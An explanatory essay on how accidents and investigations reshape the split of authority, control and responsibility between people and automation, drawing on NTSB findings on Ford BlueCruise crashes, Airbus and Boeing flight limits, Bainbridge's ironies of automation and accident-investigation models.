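# How accidents and investigations change the division of control between people and machines

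## What do authority, control and responsibility mean here?

Many machines now do part of a job that a person once did alone. Autopilots hold an airliner on course, and some cars keep themselves in lane. Someone has decided, usually long before the machine runs, which tasks belong to the person, which belong to the machine, and whose command takes priority when the two conflict. Engineers call this division of tasks function allocation. The original allocation rarely stays the same. After an accident, investigators work out what happened, and manufacturers, operators, regulators or courts may then change who is allowed to do what. It is hard to judge whether they shift power in the direction the evidence supported, and whether the system becomes safer, without separate terms for the right to act and the power to act.

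### A driver and a car that steers itself

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, using Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. The system steers and manages speed on approved highways while the driver watches the road (Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation). A Honda was stopped in his lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The road was straight and lit, and at about 75 mph the driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. He was looking mostly at the navigation screen for directions to a charging station, though the car had alerted him twice in the last half minute to look up. His final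 glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked, and the Honda's driver died.

Authority is the recognised right to decide or act in a system, including the right to overrule another party. The Ford driver had authority throughout, since he was free to brake or steer at any moment. Control is the actual power to change what the system does in the time available. He had control for most of the 12 seconds, but lost it as the distance ran out. Ability is the skill and means to notice what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. The NTSB found no sign of drink or fatigue and judged that he knew the system well, so he was able to drive but wasn't doing so. Responsibility is the duty to secure an outcome and to answer for it afterwards. Ford placed that duty on the driver, telling owners in the manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all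 times."

A person can easily have one of the four without another. Eight days later, in a work zone in Philadelphia, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit a stopped car and pushed it into a second one. The drivers of those two cars died. The Mach-E's software requested a collision warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers took between 1.5 and 2 seconds on average to respond to a sudden hazard. A driver who waited for that warning would still have had the authority to brake but not control, because there would have been no time to act.

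The same crash contains the reverse case. The driver had no right to exceed the 45 mph speed limit, but the car held 71 to 72 mph for her. Her ability was also in doubt, because the NTSB put her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit and thought she was probably using her phone.

Drivers can also be held responsible for a specific limit of a system that they were not told about. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that manages speed, not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. At long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford feared that cars would brake hard for no reason. The manual warns about the system's limits in general terms but does not mention this one, yet drivers were still responsible for it.

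### How the four should match

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, proposed a rule for keeping these things in step. They were working on prototypes of highly automated cars, and their rule amounts to an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Authority, control and responsibility each stand for a share of the control task. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, meaning their right to direct the task, and their authority should not exceed their ability. If a machine can manage at most 80 per cent of the driving, for example, leaving the driver with authority over less than 20 per cent gives the machine more authority than it can handle. It is unfair to hold people responsible for more than they have the authority or ability to do, and unwise to give someone the right to do a task they cannot do.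 Flemisch and colleagues add that whoever had more control should carry more of the responsibility. A machine cannot be held responsible, so its share falls to the people and organisations behind it.

The extreme violation, on this account, is a machine authorised to perform the entire task while the human keeps all the responsibility for the result. BlueCruise comes close to this for long stretches of highway. Besides being unfair, this arrangement creates a practical problem, because those best placed to fix a weakness in the machine may not be the ones who suffer for it.

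Designers sometimes break the rule knowingly. In one of the prototypes, the automation takes over when an emergency leaves the driver too little time to react. The driver still has the authority to take back control, despite lacking the ability to handle the emergency. Flemisch and colleagues accepted this mismatch because liability and regulatory law at the time required that drivers could always override the machine.

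Mistaken beliefs about who is in control can do as much damage as a bad allocation of control. The same account uses the term "control deficit" for cases where the driver assumes the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge. San Antonio looks very much like such a case. The driver was relying on the car, but the gaze-monitoring software rated him attentive for the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. A look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds was enough to reset its distraction timer. The prototypes guarded against such gaps with an interlock that let the automation withdraw only after clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the wheel or a pedal.

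The ordering works well enough as a check on a design, but it is less exact than its notation suggests. Nobody can measure in advance what percentage of the responsibility a driver bears. Flemisch and colleagues concede that people normally assign responsibility in words, and that percentages appear later, when a penalty is divided in a lawsuit.

### Supervision, override and limits

The San Antonio driver was supposed to be exercising supervisory control, in which a person instructs a computer, the computer runs the process, and the person watches and steps in when needed. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) sets out the five phases of supervisory control that the engineer Thomas Sheridan distinguished: planning the task, teaching the computer what it needs to know, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. Designers keep a person in this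 role because they cannot foresee everything that will happen over the life of the system.

Supervising automation is a different job from operating the machine by hand. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) describes how airline pilots went from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that control it. People may also do this job badly. The NTSB interprets decades of research as showing that humans are poorly suited to monitoring automation because they cannot sustain attention for long. If so, a design that makes the human a full-time monitor violates the Flemisch ordering from the start, regardless of who the operator is.

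In an override, a person or a machine cancels or replaces the other's command. For example, a BlueCruise driver can override the cruise control by braking, and if the driver ignores escalating alerts to look at the road, the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

People disagree about whether the human or the machine should have final authority. A long-standing principle of cockpit design gives it to the human. Inagaki rejects this as a universal rule, and his best example is an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, V1, and continue otherwise. Inagaki concludes from a mathematical analysis that the pilot should make this decision when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should make it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer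 depends on the situation. The scheme needs equipment that can detect the engine failure, so the case for the computer is weaker where detection is poor.

Designers settle some of these contests in advance by building in limits. An operator cannot exceed a hard limit but can push past a soft one against resistance. Airbus builds hard limits into its fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers translate the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus (2023) lists protections against stalling, overspeed, steep pitch and bank angles, and excessive load on the structure. These protections still work after any single failure, but several failures at once may disable some or all of them. The pilot may then gain wider authority just when the aircraft is in the worst condition. Boeing's fly-by-wire controls get heavier near a limit and set off warnings, but a pilot can exceed the limit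 by pushing harder. Cars have both kinds of limit. Some speed-assistance systems press back against the driver's foot above the speed limit, and others cap the speed electronically.

A flight test has compared the two philosophies. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), written by an airline captain for the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, examines how software limits could be reconciled with the US rule that makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. The union's test pilots flew simulated escapes from rising ground in an Airbus A330, which has hard limits, and a Boeing 777, which has soft ones. They reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits, on the premise that a pilot may one day need performance that the designers did not think to allow. Rogers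 acknowledges that this preference was subjective. The premise is reasonable, but the test provided no evidence for it, and a pilots' union has its own stake in pilot authority.

### Six questions for describing a division of control

With these terms, six questions are enough to describe any division of control and to compare a system before and after an accident. The table applies them to the BlueCruise cars of 2024.

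| Question | The BlueCruise car |
|---|---|
| Who senses? | Radars and a forward camera track the road, and another camera tracks the driver's gaze. The driver must also watch for hazards and for failures of the automation. |
| Who decides? | The driver switches the system on and sets the cruising speed. Software works out the steering and when to slow for traffic. Ford chose beforehand that cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. |
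| Who acts? | The car steers, accelerates and brakes until the driver steps in. |
| Who can overrule? | The driver can brake or steer at any time, and can switch off automatic emergency braking. The car can brake for a hazard that the driver has missed, or slow down if the driver ignores alerts. |
| How much time do they have? | About 12 seconds of clear view in San Antonio and, if no traffic blocked the view, about 5 in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia car requested its warning at most 0.2 seconds before impact. |
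| Who answers afterwards? | Ford's manual assigns responsibility to the driver. The NTSB put the driver's failure to respond first in both crashes, and listed shortcomings of the automation as contributing. |

Before either trip began, Ford made one of the decisions that mattered most. A description that covered only the driver and the software would leave that decision out.

The time available to respond is a separate question because it varies so much between machines. Inagaki notes that an airliner's collision avoidance system orders a climb or descent 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and that pilots are expected to respond within 5 seconds. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds ahead, to a driver with far less training than a pilot. These differences alone can make a division of control that works in a cockpit fail on a road.

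### From accident to change

A division of control usually changes in a series of steps, with a different party in charge of each. Investigators lead the first step, gathering evidence, but they depend on others. The NTSB made the San Antonio police and Ford parties to its investigation. Its staff removed the gaze-monitoring module from the wrecked car but needed Ford to extract and decrypt the data. A second module, which should have recorded what the sensors detected, contained no data about the crash.

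The NTSB considered the two crashes at a board meeting on 31 March 2026. Its findings lead to a probable cause, a formal statement of why the accident happened that does not assign legal fault. Investigators partly choose how far back to look for causes.

The board then issues safety recommendations, which it cannot enforce. It made six new ones in this case, to the US Department of Transportation, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and to Ford. Among other things, the NTSB wanted stronger federal standards for partial automation and changes to BlueCruise that would curb speeding and keep the driver attentive.

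No one has to act until the next step. A regulator can write a rule or press for a recall, and the trade publication WardsAuto reported that NHTSA's defects office opened its own inquiry. Legislators can set deadlines, but regulators sometimes miss them. Congress told the transport department to require technology against drunk driving in new cars by November 2024, and the department had not issued a rule by then. Courts can separately assign liability. A manufacturer can also redesign its product unprompted, or in a different way than investigators had in mind.

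After an Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw in September 1993, which Rogers recounts, a redesign made the software better at recognising a landing but left authority with the software. The aircraft had landed on a wet runway and aquaplaned. Its software released the ground spoilers and reverse thrust, which slow the aircraft, only when there was weight on both main wheels, so for valuable seconds the pilots could use neither. The investigators recommended a study of letting pilots use both in an emergency, whatever the logic indicated. The redesign instead made the speed brakes extend slightly once there was weight on a single wheel, to settle the aircraft onto the runway sooner. In 1999 pilots still had no manual override.

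The last step is return to service. For a grounded aircraft type, the regulator lifts the ban and airlines train their crews in the new arrangement. Cars are seldom taken out of service. Both of the NTSB's recommendations to Ford covered only new vehicles, so even full compliance would not change the Mach-Es already sold.

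## How do designers divide work between people and machines?

Before any customer switched on BlueCruise, Ford's engineers had decided which parts of driving it would do. Designers have published methods for making such decisions since 1951. Each method gives a definite procedure, but none accounts well for how automating some tasks changes the work left to the person.

### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control for the US National Research Council. One chapter contains eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, reprinted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011). According to these statements, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods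 and recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with great force, doing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computing, and doing many things at once.

A designer who takes the list literally breaks the job into functions and assigns each one to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. In air traffic control, the machine would track every aircraft and calculate when two paths will cross, and the controller would decide what to do about a pilot who sounds confused.

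The list leaves out boredom, fatigue and cost, and it gives no guidance when people and machines both do a task well or when neither does. It also fixes the division once, although an operator's workload may change from minute to minute. Machines can now do some of the tasks it assigned to people. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou cited chess, face recognition under some conditions, and machine learning as a form of reasoning from cases. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. A designer who reapplied the list every few years would keep moving work from people to machines.

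Fitts later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Yet a 1997 review of practice, which de Winter and Dodou cite, found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested it on a task that a person and a robot perform together.

### Ten levels and four stages

The Fitts list assigns each function to either a person or a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, for which neither choice worked well. Murky water and delayed signals made it hard for a person to steer every movement by hand, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore proposed a scale of ten levels that includes ways to share the work. The table paraphrases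 the version that engineers usually quote, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help. The person decides and acts. |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options. |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few. |
| 4 | Suggests one option. |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves. |
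| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts. |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request. |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it. |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person. |

The level a designer picks determines who may start an action, who may stop it and what the person is told. The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks because it changes what happens when the operator is distracted. At level 5 the machine waits until the person agrees, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action. How useful that veto is also depends on how much time the person has to use it.

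A single level of automation describes few real systems, because a machine may do all the sensing and none of the deciding. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and proposed that designers choose a level for each.

An airliner's collision avoidance system, for example, automates some stages more than others. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time left before the closest approach, so both information gathering and analysis are highly automated. The decision stage is at level 4, because the computer picks one manoeuvre, such as a climb, and announces it as a resolution advisory. If the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand, the action stage is at level 1.

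The designer next considers how this profile is likely to affect the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. Suppose a designer considers raising only the action stage to level 7, so that the autopilot flies the manoeuvre and then reports it. The pilot's workload would fall at a critical moment, and the system would no longer have to wait for a human response. But pilots would get less practice at the manoeuvre and might watch the traffic less closely, and no pilot could stop a wrong choice before the autopilot acted on it. Level 6 would give the pilot time to veto the manoeuvre, but with so few seconds before the closest approach, any useful veto period would use up much of the time for escape.

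The scheme usefully makes the designer ask these questions one stage at a time. But it gives no way to weigh a few seconds of delay against a gradual loss of skill, so the designer still has to judge. Predictions about the person are also unreliable. Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control and found that models from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, did little to predict performance. The levels also cover only what the computer does, not what the rules require of the person. For example, level 4 is a suggestion, but pilots are supposed to treat a resolution advisory as an order.

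### What is left for the operator

Many designers follow none of these methods. They automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, whose job becomes a by-product of the automation. This practice is known as leftover allocation. Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" of automation, by which they mean automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

Cost explains much of this. *Three laws good*, by Cook, Simpson and colleagues in the maritime business of the defence company BAE Systems, gives the example of software that steers a vessel using several movable control surfaces. If each surface may be working or broken, four surfaces give 16 combinations and eight give 256. Engineers have to show that the software copes with every combination they want it to handle. It is cheaper to automate the case where everything works and hand the vessel to the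 operator when something breaks. Operators steered the vessel before it was automated, which may reassure designers that they will manage again, but the old crew was probably larger and steered every day.

The psychologist James Reason noted that if engineers can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it. People are then left with the tasks that nobody can describe exactly. Cook and colleagues call this "residualisation", and it can happen even when designers use the Fitts list carefully.

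### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automation changes the operator's job. She wrote mainly about process plants, where a control room crew watches over machinery that runs itself. A designer may consider operators unreliable and want to eliminate them, she argued, but designers make errors too, and someone still has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

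People are poor at monitoring. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

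Even an operator who pays perfect attention cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen. The plant uses a computer for certain decisions because it makes them faster than a person and takes more variables into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the designer installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to see on what grounds the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

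Operators who mostly monitor a process gradually lose the skills they need to take it over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. Operators also forget what they know about the plant, because people recall best what they use often. To take over, they also need to know the plant's current state. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a picture of it, but an operator who takes over from failing automation has to act without one. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

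Yet this operator gets the hardest cases, because automation usually hands over control when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. So the person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to produce the opposite. Her final irony is therefore that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

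Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators could gain time with responses they had practised until they no longer had to think about them. She also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Operators at one plant already did this unofficially, switching to manual control at night unless managers were present. Simulators also help, but they cannot prepare operators for specific faults that nobody has imagined.

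The paper is five pages long and draws on a modest set of studies, so readers cannot use it to estimate how quickly skills fade in a given job or how often takeovers fail. Its argument is strongest when the steps are taken together, because a designer might fix the monitoring problem with better alarms and still leave the operator out of practice.

Fitts's team had foreseen much of this. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the team urged great caution in its 1951 report about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. The team predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose manual skill, and recommended giving people active tasks. Later designers used the team's list but mostly ignored its warnings.

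### Does automation replace work or change it?

Dekker and Woods (2002) went further than Bainbridge, whose argument allows for a better list. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, they thought no list could be good enough. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Designers who use such lists assume they can move one function from a person to a machine without changing anything else. Dekker and Woods objected that automation transforms the work itself, so people have to develop new skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work together instead of who does what.

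*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) recounts a study of heart surgery in which anaesthetic teams adapted to new technology for monitoring patients' blood pressure. The machine was meant to take over part of the monitoring, but technicians had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors and arrange the display before each operation so that the team could follow rapid changes in pressure. The teams came to call this display the "normal" screen, despite the work needed to set it up. Comparing the strengths of people and machines would not have predicted this extra work.

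People also redistribute work among themselves once a system is running. *Integrated System Design* (Naikar and Elix, 2016) describes field studies of aircraft carriers and a fire department, both of which have strict formal hierarchies. Under pressure, the right to decide moved to whoever had the relevant information or expertise, even if that person was junior. The studies mostly concern how people divide work with each other, so they are indirect evidence about machines, but they suggest that the division set at the design stage may not be the one in use when an accident happens.

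The standard reply is that designers still need some method. An engineer can't decide whether a car may brake on its own from the advice to "help them get along". De Winter and Dodou add that theories of cooperation between people and machines are hard to test because they make few definite predictions. They cite the researcher Gavan Lintern, who argued that nobody who abandons function allocation can expect engineers to listen.

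This reply is sound but limited, because De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers have already made. A theory can accurately describe what designers usually do and still be bad advice. If anything, the list's accuracy is a reason for concern, since designers usually automate the routine work and leave people the rest.

Aerospace engineers Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett offered a way to keep function allocation while taking the criticism seriously. Their *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014) sets five conditions. Each party must be capable of each function it receives, and of all of them together. The division must be workable with reasonable teamwork, and it must support the work as it changes over time. It must also result from deliberate design decisions, which rules out leftover allocation.

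With So Young Kim, they also proposed measures that designers can apply to a simulation of a system before building it. One measure identifies functions that a machine performs while a person remains responsible for the result, the mismatch that Flemisch and colleagues warned against. Pritchett and her co-authors add that the person then has to monitor the machine, a task that may not appear in the original division of work. The requirements are more useful for finding a bad division than for choosing between two acceptable ones.

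### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus's hard flight limits and Boeing's soft ones reflect the same disagreement about human ability.

The best argument for Airbus's hard limits is that they help in the first seconds of an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees rising ground can pull the stick all the way back, and the software will hold the aircraft close to the most lift the wing can give without stalling. Without a hard limit, the pilot has to find that point by feel while frightened. The pilots' union's own flight test fits this argument, since its pilots escaped more consistently in the Airbus. So does the Hudson River ditching of January 2009, when birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 and everyone on board survived. The NTSB noted that the software's protections let the captain pull the stick fully back just before touchdown without risking a stall.

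The best argument for Boeing's soft limits is that designers do not know everything. They set limits years in advance, and software applies them using sensors that can fail. If the designers or the sensors are wrong, a pilot can override a soft limit but not a hard one. Supporters of pilot authority often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power on one engine over the Pacific in February 1985, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, roughly twice the load Boeing had designed the structure for, and landed the damaged aircraft with everyone alive. Nobody knows whether a hard limit on load would have left enough height to recover.

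The example can also support the opposing argument, because that 747 had no fly-by-wire limits of either kind, and limits on bank and pitch might have prevented the dive. It also supports Bainbridge's warning about hidden faults, since the autopilot had been compensating for the lost thrust and the aircraft rolled over after the autopilot could no longer do so.

Giving pilots final authority helps only if they use it. A FlightGlobal comment article, written after several accidents involving cockpit automation, argued that most pilots would correct a first officer's mistake but few acted as decisively when a computer seemed to be wrong, and it attributed this to training. The article gave no figures, but if it is right, soft limits protect people less than their supporters hope. Hard limits are the stronger choice for emergencies that designers have foreseen, provided the sensors work. The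 argument for soft limits depends on emergencies that designers did not foresee or in which sensors fail, and nobody knows how common those are.

### What certification assumes about people

Both manufacturers must persuade a regulator that an aircraft is safe, and they rely partly on assumptions about the crew to do so. Engineers grade each possible failure by its effect, taking into account how the pilots are likely to respond. Under US and European guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's workload but leaves them able to cope, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. Assuming that pilots will respond correctly can therefore let a manufacturer fit a component that fails ten thousand times as often.

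The arithmetic shows how much weight the pilots then carry. If a wrong response always leads to a crash, then:

crash rate = failure rate × chance of a wrong response

If a failure occurs once every 100,000 hours, pilots must respond correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 to keep crashes to one in a billion hours. Cook and colleagues consider claims about human success on demand very weak, yet designs often require operators to respond quickly and get it right the first time. They also criticise the common argument that people must contribute little to the risk because the automation is in charge nearly all the time, when the remaining minutes are the difficult ones.

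To respond correctly, the pilot has to notice the failure, work out what it is, remember what to do and do it in time. US guidance for testing autopilots allows a pilot three seconds to react in cruise, or one second on approach. That time is counted only from when the pilot has recognised the failure, which is the step Bainbridge's monitor is worst at.

Manufacturers and airlines rely on training to make up the difference. In *Safer Systems*, Hollnagel (2021) revives Taylor and Garvey's 1959 argument that training which works in normal conditions becomes unreliable under stress because people fall back on what comes naturally. Designers also count on operators to handle whatever written procedures omit but, as Bainbridge complained, train them mainly to follow instructions.

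Such assumptions can survive certification because the failures that would test them are rare. An accident may be the first time an ordinary crew faces such a failure without preparation. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the pilots had to counter software that nobody had told them about, according to Hollnagel and Dekker.

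## How do investigators decide what the person and the machine each did?

When an accident exposes a wrong assumption about the operator, investigators have to work out what the person did, what the machine did and why. They can establish part of this from recordings and wreckage. The rest depends on the purpose of the inquiry, how far back they look and their model of how accidents happen, so two competent teams can agree on every event and still name different causes.

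### Finding causes without assigning fault

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for investigating air accidents. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can still apportion blame or liability, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires countries to keep those proceedings separate from the safety investigation.

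The NTSB follows the same principle for roads, railways, ships and pipelines as well as aircraft. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), define its investigations as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties", which do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Its investigators can still enter a crash site, take possession of the wreckage, and subpoena witnesses, medical records and phones. They alone decide when and how anyone tests the evidence.

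Investigators also need people who know the machine, who often work for its manufacturer. The NTSB therefore invites companies and public bodies to join investigations as parties. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties may not send lawyers. They help gather the facts and check the factual reports. They take no part in the analysis, but they can submit proposed findings. The NTSB can expel a party that withholds information. Working with parties gives the agency expertise it lacks, but it also means relying on firms that have a stake in the findings.

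In a trial, each side presents the evidence that helps it, and the court must decide the claim in front of it with a binding verdict. Investigators can name several causes, including some that broke no law, but nobody has to act on their conclusions. The U.S. Code bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB report in a civil action for damages. *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*, by the law firm CSH Law, explains that in practice courts may admit the factual portions but not the probable cause. Trials sometimes reach a different answer from the NTSB's. *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, cites cases in which the NTSB found a pilot at fault and a lawsuit later uncovered facts it had missed. The association has an interest in defending pilots, but the NTSB also accepts that it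 can be wrong and will revisit a probable cause if new evidence appears.

Safety investigations and criminal cases are hard to keep apart. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common cause of delay in publishing air accident reports, because some countries let prosecutors restrict investigators' access to evidence. In March 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 to make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. The change applies from November 2028. In the United States, the police or the FBI take the lead if an event turns out to be a crime, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

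### Where the search for causes stops

Every cause has earlier causes. The driver in the Philadelphia crash did not brake, Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at that speed, and no federal standard required anything better. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), argued that the events don't determine where an investigator should stop tracing causes. Investigators apply a stop rule that depends on their purpose, often without noticing.

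Investigators who want to explain an accident trace its causes back until they reach a familiar one that seems a reasonable explanation. If they want to improve the system, they look for a cause they know how to fix. If they want to assign responsibility, they stop at a person who made an error while "in power of control" of their own acts. Rasmussen thought the search for someone responsible was likely to go wrong because it draws attention to the people closest to the accident, who may have had little power to change what happened. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish later called such a person a "moral crumple zone".

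The other two rules can also lead investigators to stop at the operator, because human error is a familiar explanation and retraining is a well-known cure. Even when a part has broken, Rasmussen noted, investigators tend to ask whether a more alert or better trained operator could have prevented the harm. In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB established that another car travelling ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments earlier, so an attentive driver could avoid it. That finding matters, but an investigator who stopped there would never reach Ford's decision about stationary vehicles.

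### Judging decisions with the outcome known

Investigators know the outcome of an operator's decisions, which the operator did not know when making them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of that knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave Israeli students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. He did not tell one group the result, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

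Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, compared with 57 per cent among those who believed the British had won. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21 per cent among students who did not know the result and 38 per cent among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they still gave inflated estimates. Telling investigators to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent this bias.

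A study of doctors comes closer to the work of professional investigators than one of students guessing about an obscure war. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The reviewers rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent. Strictly, this is a different bias, since they were judging the quality of the care and not how predictable the harm was. But investigators are open to both biases, and fatal accidents get the most thorough investigations.

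Investigators usually guard against hindsight by reconstructing what the operator could see and know at each moment, but this helps only in part. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, but anyone who reads that estimate already knows that he needed to look for the Honda.

### What the model tells investigators to look for

Investigators also start with a model of how accidents happen. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight investigation manuals. All eight used a model in which several causes combine, but each leads in one direction, towards the accident. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation identifies reflect the assumptions of its model, and that people then fix those causes. They studied manuals and not investigators at work, so the paper cannot show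 how often an experienced investigator looks beyond the manual.

The oldest models describe an accident as a chain of events, each leading to the next, in which removing any one event would have prevented the accident. The psychologist James Reason replaced the chain with layers of defence, such as alarms, procedures and trained operators. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are errors by people at the scene, and others are "latent" conditions that managers or designers created long before.

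Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's idea into a checklist for US naval aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). It has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An investigator starts with the unsafe act and works upwards.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a different model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In it, accidents happen when a system fails to keep its behaviour within safe limits, which is possible even if no part breaks. In the investigation method based on STAMP, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the analyst draws a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the process, from the software up to managers and regulators, with the commands each one gives and the information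 each one gets back. For each controller, they then work out what it was supposed to keep safe, which of its commands were missing, wrong or badly timed, and why its actions seemed right at the time. Often the reason is that the controller's model of the process was wrong.

An invented accident shows how the two approaches can differ. A computer fills a storage tank with solvent from a ship and should close the valve when the tank is 90 per cent full. One night the level gauge sticks at 70 per cent, so the computer keeps filling. A separate switch near the top of the tank sets off an alarm. The alarm has sounded falsely 30 times in the past month, and because delays are expensive, a supervisor has told operators to stop a delivery only if the screen confirms the problem. The operator checks the screen, sees 70 per cent and silences the alarm. Six minutes later the tank overflows and the solvent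 catches fire.

An investigator using HFACS begins with the unsafe act, which here is the operator silencing a genuine alarm. The preconditions include the operator having learned to distrust the alarm. The supervisor had tolerated the false alarms, and the company had neglected maintenance. The obvious remedy is to repair each layer and add another. Wiring the switch directly to the valve moves authority from the operator to the machine, because the tank then stops filling whatever the operator does.

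A CAST analyst would notice that the operator and the computer relied on the same gauge, so the operator had no independent way to find out that the computer was wrong. She formally had the authority to stop the delivery, but the supervisor's instruction had removed most of it. The supervisor heard about every delay but none of the alarms. The analyst might recommend adding a second gauge, giving operators the right to stop a delivery based on the alarm alone, and giving a maintenance manager the power to suspend deliveries until the alarm works properly. The last two changes would move authority from the supervisor to the operators and the maintenance manager.

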